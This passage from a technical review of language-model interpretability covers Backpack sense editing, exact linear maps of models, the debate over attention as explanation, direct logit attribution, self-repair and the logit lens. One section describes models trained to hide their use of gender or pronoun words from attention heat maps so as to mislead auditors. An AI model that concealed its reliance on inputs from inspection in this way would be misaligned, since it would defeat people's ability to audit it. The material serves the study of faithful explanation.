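| Transformer, no edit | 7.02 |
| Transformer, gender direction removed from the profession word | 6.72 |
| Backpack, no edit | 4.34 |
| Backpack, sense 10 removed | 2.88 |
| Backpack, sense 10 reduced by the best amount for each profession | 2.16 |

The edit worked far better in the Backpack, though a good deal of bias remained, which must come from other senses. Hewitt and colleagues have no strong hypothesis about why the Backpack was less biased before the edit.

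In another experiment, they replaced the direction for "Apple" in the senses of "MacBook" with the one for "HP". The model then wrote about HP's computers when given a prompt about the MacBook. This demonstration has only a few samples, so it doesn't show how reliable such edits are.

The later paper *Model Editing with Canonical Examples* (Hewitt, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gave models one simple sentence per fact, such as "The capital of Mauritius is Port Louis", and tested whether they could use the fact in more complex paragraphs. The edited models had to stay almost as good as before at predicting general text. Retraining about 10 of the Backpack's roughly 800,000 sense vectors for each example improved the success rate by 4.8%, compared with 0.3% for the next best method. Adding the resulting change in the Backpack's logits to those of GPT-J, a model 35 times larger, also worked better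 than editing GPT-J directly (4.1% against 1.0%) under the strictest limit on how much worse general prediction could get. An algorithm chose which senses to retrain, so the result shows that the design is easy to edit even if no one understands the senses.

### Influence through the weights

The sum doesn't show why a sense got its weight. Suppose a model completes "The film was not good, it was" with "terrible". Hewitt and colleagues say that people often doubt whether a sum of sense vectors can handle negation, and they reply that the transformer can recognize the negation and adjust the weights. That seems right, but then the senses of "not" might contribute almost nothing to the logit for "terrible", even if the model would write "wonderful" without "not". The influence of "not" would be counted in the contributions of other words, as with x₂ under rule A.

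The fixed senses restrict the model, since it can only combine vectors that belong to tokens in the text, but how much they restrict it is uncertain. A text of 100 tokens supplies 1,600 sense vectors, and Hewitt and colleagues note that with enough independent vectors, a sufficiently complex network could use them as an arbitrary set of building blocks. They do not know whether Backpacks are as expressive as transformers. Their models were small, so it is also unknown whether the design works at larger sizes.

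This dependence on context is also why Hewitt and colleagues say a Backpack is not a generalized additive model. They expect a language model without this dependence would be too weak. Asked whether Backpacks are inherently interpretable, they answer "No, but we believe no architecture is." They make the narrower claim that intervening on a sense has a predictable effect, and that how useful this is depends on how well the senses have specialized.

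### A whole language model as a linear map for one input

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) shows that an ordinary language model can also be written as an exact sum of this kind, without retraining. In many current models, each nonlinear step has the form A(x) × x, where the factor A(x) depends on the input. If one runs the model on a text, records every A(x) and then treats these factors as constants, only multiplication and addition remain. The whole model then reduces to one matrix per input token. Multiplying each token's embedding (the vector that enters the first layer) by its matrix and adding the results gives the final hidden state.

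Golden freezes three kinds of quantity:

- the number by which each normalization layer divides its input,
- the gates in the feed-forward layers, which set how much of each signal passes through, and
- the attention weights, which set how much each position draws on the others.

For Qwen 3 14B, the sum matches the true result with a relative error below 10⁻¹³, which is no more than rounding error.

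The Swish function multiplies x by a gate that depends on x. At x = 2 the gate is 0.88, so freezing the gate there gives the linear function 0.88 × x.

| x | True output | Frozen version |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| −2 | −0.24 | −1.76 |

The frozen version is right only at x = 2. Even its slope there is wrong, 0.88 instead of 1.09, because the gate opens further as x rises. The frozen version ignores the part of the change that comes from the gate, which is the part Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola penalize. The word "locally" in Golden's title is therefore misleading, and a later version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, describes the models as "pointwise" linear. In networks with simpler gates that are either fully open or fully shut, the same map can hold throughout a small region of inputs, but according to Golden, the map in a language model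 becomes extremely different a short distance away.

Golden replies that this matters less for language models, because real inputs are always whole tokens, never points in between. This is fair for tiny changes, but people also want to know what would happen if "bridge" were "tunnel". Swapping the word changes the gates, the divisors and the attention weights, so the old map can't be used to work out the result either. Even the next token of the same text needs a new set of matrices.

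Exactness alone is no more informative than rule C, since for any nonzero vector and any other vector, there is a matrix that maps the first exactly onto the second. Golden's matrices are more interesting because they come from the model's intermediate values. On the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", a few directions dominate each matrix, and many of them correspond to related tokens such as "bridge", "highway" and "exit". The predicted token also appears among them, but that is weaker evidence because it would appear in the matrix from rule C too.

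Golden also used the maps to steer text. Applying the map for "The Golden Gate" to the embeddings of "Here is a painting of the" and mixing the result into a middle layer made Qwen 3 8B continue with the Golden Gate Bridge. Golden takes this as confirmation that the map captures real meaning. It shows that the map carries the concept, but a matrix that pushed every input toward the bridge would have the same effect. The published results are also limited to one example for each of three models.

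To describe more than one input, Golden suggests computing the maps for many texts and looking for patterns among them. Other researchers estimate a single approximate map for many inputs. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) does this for language models that take images. One image would be enough to find the map if the model were linear, but its nonlinearity makes the estimates noisy. The Jacobian lens, as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes it, replaces the later layers of a language model with their ordinary derivatives, averaged over many prompts and positions. The same matrix applies to every new text, but it does not reproduce the model's output exactly.

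## Attention weights: exact mixing proportions inside one layer

Golden's map treats a language model's attention weights as constants. Years earlier, researchers had argued over whether attention weights alone could explain a model's output. They look like an explanation because an attention layer gives every token a positive weight, the weights add up to one, and a heat map can show them over the text.

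### How attention works

An attention layer collects information from several positions in a text. In a transformer, it does the following for each position:

1. It multiplies the hidden states by trained matrices, which gives the current position a query vector and every position a key vector and a value vector.
2. It multiplies the query with each key, entry by entry, adds up the results, and divides by the square root of the number of entries. This gives each position a score.
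3. It applies softmax to the scores, which turns them into positive weights with a sum of one.
4. It multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds them up.

Most attention layers do this mixing several times in parallel, each time with different matrices. Each copy is called an attention head, and the layer adds up their outputs.

The models in the early debate were simpler text classifiers. They had an encoder that computed one vector per word, a single attention layer that mixed these vectors, and usually a linear output head. If w is the head's list of weights for one output, then

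logit = sum over positions of attention weight × (vector · w)

Suppose a classifier scores "a complete waste" for positive sentiment, with made-up attention scores of 1.8, 0 and 1.1. Softmax raises e to each of these powers, which gives about 6, 1 and 3, and then divides each result by their total, about 10.

| Position | Attention weight | Vector · w | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a" | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
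| "complete" | 0.1 | −2.0 | −0.2 |
| "waste" | 0.3 | −5.0 | −1.5 |

The logit is −2.0. A heat map of the weights would highlight "a", although the position of "waste" supplies three quarters of the logit. The weight is one of the two factors in a contribution, and because it is never negative, it can't show whether a position raises or lowers an output's logit.

The sum gives the exact effect of changing the weights while the vectors stay fixed. For example, moving 0.1 of the weight from "a" to "waste" would lower the logit by 0.45. But the vector at "a" may already contain information about "waste". Most of the classifiers in the debate used a recurrent encoder, such as a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the text word by word in both directions and keeps a running memory, so each vector can depend on every word.

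### Weak correlations and interchangeable weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argue that if attention weights explain predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They trained models to classify movie reviews, tweets, news and hospital records, to answer questions about a text, and to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

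The test of agreement compared the ranking of words in each text by attention weight with two other rankings. One used gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in a word (with the attention weights held fixed). The other used the change in the output when a word was removed. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.

With an LSTM encoder, the average correlation between attention weights and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset. With an encoder that processes each word separately, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. The results for leaving words out were similar. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that unimportant words, ranked more or less at random, may have lowered these correlations. But the same noise should have affected the correlation between gradients and the effects of leaving words out, which was usually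 much higher.

They then changed the weights of trained models and kept the vectors fixed. For one negative review, the original weights emphasized "waste", and the model gave a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. Weights that instead emphasized "was" gave the same probability, and shuffling the weights at random typically changed it by only 0.006. A systematic search found very different weights with nearly the same output for many texts in every dataset. The main exception was patients whom the model classified as diabetic, probably because a few words in their records determine the classification.

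The formula for the logit may explain why the weights often mattered so little. A probability of 0.01 corresponds to a logit of about −4.6. If the encoder has spread the verdict across the text so that every vector scores −4.6, any weights that add up to one will give a logit of −4.6. The word "waste" could still be why all the vectors score so low. Jain and Wallace also suspect that the encoder's mixing is responsible, and Bastings and Filippova report later work that found LSTM vectors to be very similar across positions. When researchers trained the vectors to differ more, erasing highly weighted positions changed decisions more easily.

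### Erasing the most heavily weighted items

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested the weaker claim that attention weights identify the most important vectors entering the attention layer, whatever words those vectors represent. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to one, and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. The tasks were identifying a question's topic and predicting a review's rating.

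Erasing the item with the highest weight usually affected the output more than erasing a random item. However, in models that weight whole sentences, neither erasure changed the decision for 84% to 90% of texts, even though these models typically weighted ten sentences or fewer. Some of these cases don't count against attention weights as explanations, since several sentences may each be enough to show that a question is about sports.

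Serrano and Smith next erased items in ranked order until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few erasures. Ranking by weight usually beat a random order, but ranking by the gradient with respect to each weight often needed far fewer erasures. In every model whose encoder mixes words, the gradient ranking beat the weight ranking at least 1.6 times as often as it lost.

With a linear head and fixed vectors, this gradient measures how strongly a vector favors the predicted answer over the others, so it is close to the factor "vector · w", which a heat map leaves out. The product of the gradient and the weight includes both factors, and it often did slightly better still.

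The encoder also affected how many erasures it took to change a decision. It took fewer when the encoder mixed each word only with its near neighbors, and fewer still when the encoder did no mixing. With no mixing, the weights ranked items about as well as gradients did, or better. This is consistent with the idea that much of the trouble with the weights comes from mixing before the attention layer.

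### Could a trained model use the other weights?

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the weak correlations convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. An average movie review in these data has 179 words, and so 179 weights. The weights only have to add up to one and give the right logit, which leaves 177 directions in which they can vary. A search that can choose new weights for each text separately should therefore be expected to succeed.

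A trained model doesn't have this freedom. A single attention component computes the weights for every text using the same parameters, which are trained together with the rest of the model. There may be no setting of those parameters that produces the alternative weights for every text. Jain and Wallace concede that the attention component might be unlikely to produce their alternatives.

Wiegreffe and Pinter propose four tests:

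- **Equal weights.** They retrained the LSTM models with every weight fixed at the same value. If a model does just as well this way, its attention weights are a poor test of anything. They dropped two news datasets for this reason.
- **Random starts.** They trained eight models from different starting values to see how much the weights vary anyway. The weights were stable for single sentences from movie reviews, but varied a lot for patients without diabetes.
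- **Borrowed weights.** They gave a simple network that processes each word separately the weights from another model, and measured how well it learned the task.
- **A trained adversary.** They trained a second LSTM model to match the original model's outputs while using attention weights as different as possible.

The table gives F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms and equal 1 for a perfect classifier.

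| Model | Diabetes | Anemia | Review sentences | Full reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network, its own weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple network, LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
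| Simple network, adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network did better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, so the LSTM's weights contain information about which words matter for the task. This is weaker evidence that the LSTM relied on those words. On full reviews, the simple network scored only 0.700 with the adversary's weights, but the adversary itself scored 0.905 with them. The adversary's vectors evidently carried enough information that it didn't need useful weights.

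The adversaries also address the objection that choosing separate weights for each text allows too much freedom. On full reviews, the distance between the adversary's weights and the original ones was 0.615, out of a maximum of 0.69, and the F1 score did not fall. On the diabetes data, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.690 at a similar distance. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that searching for separate weights for each text had made the weights seem much easier to change than they are, but that trained models with quite different weights and similar outputs do exist.

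### Models trained to hide a word

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, considered a developer who wants to mislead an auditor. They chose words that a model needs for its task and added a penalty for attention to them:

penalty = −λ × log(1 − total attention on the chosen words)

In one task, the model had to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. The researchers had removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data, so gender words were a useful clue. In another, it had to identify a person's gender when only the pronouns revealed it. In a third, it had to judge the sentiment of a movie review followed by an irrelevant sentence, and the whole review was the forbidden part. The table gives accuracy, with the share of attention on the chosen words in brackets. BERT is a transformer that Google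 released in 2018.

| Model and task | Chosen words deleted | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, surgeon or physician | 93.3% | 96.4% (50.3%) | 96.7% (under 0.01%) |
| LSTM, gender from pronouns | 63.3% | 100% (96.8%) | 100% (under 0.000001%) |
| BERT, sentiment | 50.4% | 90.8% (59.0%) | 90.6% (under 0.001%) |
| Word-by-word model, sentiment | 48.9% | 70.7% (48.4%) | 48.4% (8.7%) |

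Except in the last row, the models kept their accuracy, which they could not have done without the chosen words. Pruthi and colleagues showed three graduate students the predicted occupations with heat maps. When the heat maps showed ordinary weights, the students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. When they showed the penalized model's weights, the students judged that gender had influenced none, although that model relied on gender too. They rated the penalized model's heat maps almost as trustworthy as the ordinary ones, at 2.67 out of 4 compared with 3.00.

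The models used the words while giving them little attention weight in at least two ways. The LSTM passed the information to neighboring positions before the attention layer. On the pronoun task, it was still right more than 99% of the time with the weights on all pronouns set to zero. The word-by-word model could not pass information between positions, and its accuracy fell to about 50% in the same test. Training had instead made its pronoun vectors longer, which offset their small weights. A weight of 0.01 on a vector that scores 300 contributes as much as a weight of 0.5 on a vector that scores 6.

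An auditor who calculated the full contributions, not just the weights, would detect the long vectors. But the auditor would still miss the LSTM's use of the pronouns, because the contributions would belong to neighboring positions. Only a test on the input, such as deleting the pronouns and running the model again, would detect both.

The researchers trained these models to produce misleading heat maps, so the experiment does not show that ordinary models produce them too. It does mean an auditor can't trust a heat map without knowing how the developer trained the model.

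### Tasks that depend on attention

Most of these experiments used text classification. According to *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019), this is an unfortunate choice because making all the weights equal barely affects classifiers. Bastings and Filippova note that the same change substantially harms translation. The survey *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) reports the 2019 paper's conclusion that weights agree with importance measures and human judgments in tasks with two texts, but are not faithful explanations in tasks with one.

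The evidence for this division is mixed. In Jain and Wallace's tasks with two texts, the correlation between LSTM attention weights and gradients was also modest, at about 0.4 for pairs of sentences and 0.2 for questions about news articles. Attention was somewhat harder to manipulate in translation. When Pruthi and colleagues penalized attention to the matching words, the share of attention on those words fell from 20.6% to 7.0%, and the translation score dropped only from 24.4 to 23.7. Reducing the share to 1.1% lowered the score to 20.6, still well above the 14.9 of a model without attention.

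### Including the length of the vectors

A transformer's attention heads also produce exact sums, but each contribution is a vector:

head output = sum over positions of weight × f(hidden state)

Here f applies the value matrix and then the head's output matrix. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) propose measuring each contribution by the length of the product of the attention weight and f's output. Using the weight alone would miss differences in the length of f's output, which typically varies by about 22% around its average within a BERT head.

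Vector length matters most for the separator token that marks the end of a passage in BERT's input. Earlier work had found that many heads put very high weights on separators, yet changing those weights hardly affected predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separators' vectors tend to be shorter where their weights are higher (a rank correlation of −0.69), so they contribute little. A head may put its weight on separators when it has nothing to collect from other tokens. Common words also tend to have short vectors, although their weights are not particularly low.

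They also tested the method on German-to-English translation, where one can check which German word corresponds to each English word. Using lengths instead of weights cut the error rate in the best layer from 47.7% to 41.4%. Keeping the weights but reading them one step later, when the model takes in an English word rather than when it produces it, cut the rate to 29.8%. Making both changes cut it to 25.0%. GIZA++, a program designed to match words between languages, had an error rate of 21.0%.

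Lengths are still a crude summary, because two long vectors can point in opposite directions and cancel, and a long vector can be irrelevant to the logit in question. Like raw weights, lengths also describe only a single layer.

### Weights that the output does not determine

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, prove that different attention weights can give exactly the same head output. Suppose that three tokens have the values 0, 1 and 2 (single numbers, for simplicity). All of these weights give an output of 1:

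(⅓, ⅓, ⅓), (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.6, 0.2)

If a text has n tokens and the head's value vectors have d entries, the attention weights can change in at least n − d − 1 independent directions without affecting the output, while still adding up to one. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries, so a text of 128 tokens leaves at least 63 such directions. Similarly, a GAM with identical inputs can divide their combined effect among them in different ways without changing its output.

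Brunner and colleagues suggest removing the part of the weights that has no effect, and they call the rest effective attention. In the example, all three patterns reduce to (0, 0.2, 0.4), which still gives an output of 1 but no longer adds up to one. Effective attention can also be negative. In BERT, it is identical to raw attention for texts of fewer than 64 tokens and becomes less similar as texts get longer. The large weights on separators in the middle layers disappear, which agrees with Kobayashi and colleagues' findings.

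In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) defend the explanatory value of attention using a version of the weights that still adds up to one. It reduces all three patterns to one third each. But some weights can come out negative, so they aren't always proportions. For example, (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) becomes about (0.76, 0.33, −0.09).

How much the theorem matters in practice depends on which alternative weights count. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) counts only those that the head's own queries and keys could produce, a restriction much like Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection. This seems the right standard for asking what a model could have done. But even if the head could not produce any other weights, the theorem would still show that some differences between heat maps have no effect on the output. The model does compute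 one particular set of weights, but part of that set may be irrelevant to the output.

### Tracing weights across layers

Abnar and Zuidema (*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, 2020) try to trace the mixing back to the input tokens. A transformer adds each attention layer's output to its input, so they average each layer's attention weights equally with the identity matrix, which represents each token's own previous state. Their first method, attention rollout, multiplies these adjusted weights along every path through the layers and adds the products.

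Suppose that in the second layer, token A draws 0.7 from itself and 0.3 from token B, and that in the first layer A drew 0.2 from B, while B drew 0.5 from itself. The share of B's input in A is then

0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.29

Their other method, attention flow, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so the flow in this example is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5.

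Abnar and Zuidema tested both on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They compared the results with the effect of replacing each word with a blank. In the last layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 for raw weights, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. Raw weights in the first layer, where attention has not yet mixed the tokens, reached 0.69. But on a pretrained model that classifies sentiment, no method's correlation with gradients exceeded 0.14.

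Rollout and flow both ignore the value vectors and the feed-forward layers between attention layers, so the shares they compute are not an exact account of the hidden states. Both methods also produce the same shares whichever output is being explained. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) addresses this by combining attention with gradients and with scores passed backward from a particular output. It also criticizes the tests of rollout and flow for comparing them only with raw attention.

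### Input attribution as an alternative

Bastings and Filippova question whether attention should be used as an explanation at all. Researchers who use it this way usually want to tell a developer which input words mattered most for a prediction. Input attribution methods were made for this, and most follow the whole computation from input to output. Several of the studies above judge attention by how well it agrees with these methods, so one might as well use the methods directly. Computing gradients takes one line of code and one extra backward pass.

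This argument is persuasive for that purpose, but it doesn't make input attribution reliable. Bastings and Filippova themselves warn that some methods give unintuitive results and that erasing words can create texts unlike any in the training data. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem also applies to some of these methods, such as Integrated Gradients. The safest alternative is therefore to replace a word with a sensible substitute and run the model again.

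Attention is still worth studying for other reasons. Bastings and Filippova mention research that identifies what individual heads do, and an experiment in which people finished a task faster when shown attention weights trained on human judgments.

### Large language models

A heat map is harder to defend for current large language models. They have many attention layers, so nearly all their weights apply to vectors that earlier layers have mixed. They also accept long texts. With 10,000 tokens and value vectors of 128 entries, the formula of Brunner and colleagues gives at least 9,871 directions in which a head's weights can change without affecting its output. In models that generate text from left to right, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, and Abnar and Zuidema warn that this biases both rollout and their other method toward the start of the text.

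A language model that could not move information between positions would be useless for most purposes, so the objection that classifiers hardly need attention does not apply to language models. Intervening on a head's attention weights can therefore reveal a good deal about the head, even if the weights alone do not explain an output.

Recent research tends to give attention weights a smaller role. Golden's 2025 map holds them fixed, and so do attribution graphs, which trace how a language model's internal features affect one another. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) still applies rollout to transformers that predict a number from a set of features, but states that the results describe propagation through attention, not the exact evolution of the hidden states.

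### Disagreements about words and about facts

Part of the dispute was about the word "explanation". Jain and Wallace wanted a heat map to be exclusive, meaning that if very different weights give the same prediction, neither set explains it. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention offers "an explanation; not the explanation", and that if an explanation only has to be plausible, the way to test it is to ask people. No experiment on a model can decide between these definitions. If a review calls a film both "superb" and "brilliant", and either word would be enough for the prediction, some people will accept a heat map that highlights only one of them, while Jain and Wallace would want it to highlight both.

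The adversarial models show that a trained model can use very different weights and still make similar predictions, though how far the weights can move depends on the data. This counts against heat maps as faithful explanations, and Wiegreffe and Pinter read their own result the same way. They were also right that learned weights contain real information about which words matter for a task. How well the weights of a model trained without an adversarial objective identify the words it relies on varies with the encoder and the task. Anyone who wants to use a heat map would therefore have to check it for the model at hand, by changing the words it highlights and some that it doesn't.

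## The logit lens and direct logit attribution: applying the output head to earlier parts of the model

Direct logit attribution and the logit lens link every layer of a language model to a chosen logit by applying the output head where the model itself does not. An attention heat map, by contrast, covers one layer and has no direct connection to any particular output. Direct logit attribution applies the head to the vector that each component adds, which divides the logit among the components. The logit lens applies it to the hidden state partway through the model, skipping the remaining layers. Neither method requires training.

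### The residual stream as a sum

Each layer of a transformer computes a vector from the hidden state and adds it to the hidden state. The hidden state at any depth is therefore a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. (It has nothing to do with Steerling's leftover term.) After the last layer, the total is

embedding + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + …

where the embedding is the vector for the current token, a₁ is the output of the first attention layer, and m₁ is the output of the feed-forward layer after it. One can split these further, since an attention layer adds up the outputs of its attention heads and a feed-forward layer adds up the outputs of its neurons.

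Before the output head, the model divides the total by a scale, S. In many current models, S is the root mean square of the vector's entries: square them, take the average, and take the square root. If w is the output head's list of weights for one token, then

logit = (embedding · w)/S + (a₁ · w)/S + (m₁ · w)/S + …

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) derives a formula of this kind and notes that it is linear in the components only while S stays constant. Because S depends on the total of all the components, direct logit attribution holds S fixed at its value for the current text. Each term is then one component's direct contribution, and the terms add up exactly to the logit. Deleting a component while keeping everything else the same, including S, would lower the logit by exactly that component's direct contribution.

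### What happens when the scale changes

In a small example, the hidden state has two entries and the model has three components, A, B and C. To keep the arithmetic simple, S is the length of the vector instead of its root mean square, which differs only by a constant factor. The head's weights for one token are (10, 0), so its logit is 10 times the first entry, divided by S. The components add up to (8, 6), which has length 10, so the logit is 10 × 8 / 10 = 8.

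| Component | Vector | Direct contribution | Logit without it, scale frozen | Logit without it, scale recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 2) | 5 | 3 | 6.0 |
| B | (2, 0) | 2 | 6 | 7.1 |
| C | (1, 4) | 1 | 7 | 9.6 |

Removing A leaves (3, 4), which has length 5. If the model recomputes the scale, it divides by 5 instead of 10, so B's contribution rises from 2 to 4 and C's from 1 to 2. The logit falls by 2, although A's direct contribution was 5. Removing C even raises the logit, because C mostly lengthened the vector in a direction where this token's weights are zero.

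Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the general formula. If S′ is the new scale, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × old logit + (S/S′) × change in the direct contribution

For A, this is (2 − 1) × 8 + 2 × (−5) = −2. A real model has many more components, so removing one changes the scale much less. But the logits of two tokens can differ by 10 or more, and a ratio S/S′ of only 1.02 changes a gap of 10 by 0.2. Rushing and Nanda consider 0.2 a significant part of a typical attention head's contribution.

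The recomputed scale multiplies every token's logit by the same factor. If the model adds no constants after this step, the tokens rank the same as with the frozen scale, and only their probabilities differ. Freezing the scale is therefore fairly harmless for identifying which token a component favors, but less so for predicting probabilities.

### Contributions that cancel

*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) divides logits among individual neurons and attention-head channels in 18 models. The contributions against the predicted token added up to a median of seven times the net total. This makes it hard to say how many components a prediction depends on. Accounting for 90% of the total takes between 3,000 and 200,000 components if signs are ignored, but a few dozen are enough to account for 90% of the net. Steerling's measure of concept contribution involves the same choice between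 ignoring signs and using the net.

Oskin argues that the net is the right denominator because most of the opposing contributions come from the model keeping its hidden state organized. But dividing by the net makes it easy to get a small count. In the 12-layer model that Oskin trained for most of the experiments, the opposing contributions were 20 times the net, so the supporting ones must have been about 21 times. The 53 strongest components can then add up to 90% of the net while thousands of others cancel out.

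The interventions are better evidence. In the same model, removing 13 components typically changed the predicted token, while removing 13 random ones did not. Keeping only eight components at the final position and setting the others there to zero still produced the same token, which eight random components never did in 115 predictions. However, the other positions still ran through the whole model, and attention at the final position could use their results, so the prediction depended on many more than eight components. Oskin traced the dependencies all the way back in 12 models trained by others and found that they covered 1% to 3% of each model.

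### Self-repair

The table for A, B and C assumes that removing one component leaves the other two unchanged. In a real model, later layers compute their outputs from a hidden state that includes the outputs of earlier layers, so removing an earlier component can change the later outputs.

McGrath and colleagues measured these reactions in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind language model with 7 billion weights. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and removed one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output for a different prompt. For most prompts and layers, the top token's logit fell by less than the layer's direct contribution. They had expected it to fall by at least that much, because later layers would also lose information they needed.

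In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute substantially more, a reaction McGrath and colleagues call the Hydra effect. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the top token's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two reactions together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so removing a layer with a direct contribution of 2.0 would lower the logit by only about 0.6. The compensation there was also quite regular. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the direct contribution explained 92% of its variance.

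Earlier researchers suspected that dropout causes self-repair, since it trains a model to work with parts missing. But Chinchilla self-repairs even though it was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

By contrast, direct logit attribution underestimated the importance of early layers. Removing them changed the output a great deal, but their direct contributions were close to zero because they affect the output by supplying information to later layers. Attribution graphs are an attempt to include these indirect effects by tracing how one internal feature affects the next.

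Rushing and Nanda studied single attention heads in several models, using ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They define self-repair as the difference between the actual change in the logit and the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in many heads in later layers, but it was much less regular than in the Hydra study. For the same head, it could be close to zero on one token and larger than the head's direct contribution on another. In the second case, removing a helpful head improved the prediction. Some heads had large direct contributions that were not clearly related to the effect of removing them.

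Part of this self-repair comes from the change in scale rather than from changes in later layers' outputs. On the tokens where a head contributes most, its output tends to point the same way as the rest of the hidden state, so removing it shortens that state and lowers the scale, as with A. On average across many layers and models, the change in scale alone made up for about 30% of a head's direct contribution. Rushing and Nanda treat that figure as a rough indication because they had to cap extreme values to get a usable average.

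Another part comes from a few neurons that normally offset part of the head's contribution. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit, and its output causes a later neuron to subtract 0.7. Removing the head also removes that subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's contribution in over 40% of the cases examined.

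Rushing and Nanda say that self-repair makes it unclear what a component's "true effect" is. Removing a component also puts the model into states that may not arise from any input, so some self-repair may be a side effect of the experiment. This concern motivates the validity condition of Madsen and colleagues. But the direct contribution seems to me to measure how much the component added on this run, while the effect of removal measures how the model would behave without it.

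The direct contribution can still help with the second question. Self-repair is usually incomplete, and a few components matter far more than the rest, so Rushing and Nanda expect that researchers who only want to find the important heads will often succeed. The direct contribution is less reliable for heads of borderline importance.

### Components that later ones erase

A direct contribution can be misleading even when no component is removed. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) studies a small four-layer language model. An attention head in the first layer adds a vector that stays in the residual stream through the second layer. In the third layer, six of the eight attention heads add vectors in roughly the opposite direction, which typically cancel 90.7% of it.

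To check that these heads were responding to the first one, the researchers hid its output from the part of each later head that determines what it adds. With the output hidden, 91% of the original vector remained after the third attention layer, compared with 12% normally. They suggest that the model may be clearing space in the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than the model has components.

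The decomposition of the logit is still exact, because it includes both the first head's positive term and the negative terms of the heads that cancel it. But someone who looks only at the largest positive terms will draw the wrong conclusion. Given the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and direct logit attribution attributes a substantial part of the preference for "bottom" over "top" to the first-layer head. Janiak and colleagues fed this head unrelated text 300 times. Its measured contribution hardly changed, so the head cannot have been using the prompt to work out the answer. When they ran the same test on four other heads with large contributions, those contributions changed greatly, as expected of heads that use the prompt.

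This is one head in one small model, and Janiak and colleagues chose the prompts to expose the problem. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows that larger models routinely cancel part of their own output. The paper compares the vectors that different layers add by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, neighboring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2, mostly in the first two thirds of the model. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

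Two random vectors with 4,096 entries would almost never have a similarity as low as −0.1, let alone −0.2. The later layer also responds directly to the earlier one. When Patrawala and colleagues made a layer's output larger, the next layer opposed it more strongly.

A layer almost completely reverses some of the fifty directions in which the previous layer's output is strongest, and strengthens others. Together, these fifty directions account for a bit over 15% of that output's variance. Patrawala and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a layer adds several possible meanings and the next removes those that don't fit the context. For the "202" in "1,808,202", a layer might add "hundred", "thousand" and "million". Whatever the reason, a layer may make a large direct contribution that the next layer mostly removes.

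### The logit lens

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT* (2020). The method takes the hidden state after some layer, normalizes it, and applies the output head, which gives a probability for every token. Doing this after each layer shows how the top token changes through the model.

In the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, the logit lens often gave sensible predictions many layers before the last. After "GPT-3, an", intermediate layers gave "enormous" and "massive". After "model with 175", where the correct next word was "billion", intermediate layers gave "million" and the final layers gave a comma. In another test, the text repeated a phrase that had earlier ended in "plasma". The model correctly predicted "plasma", but the word became the top prediction only in the very last layers.

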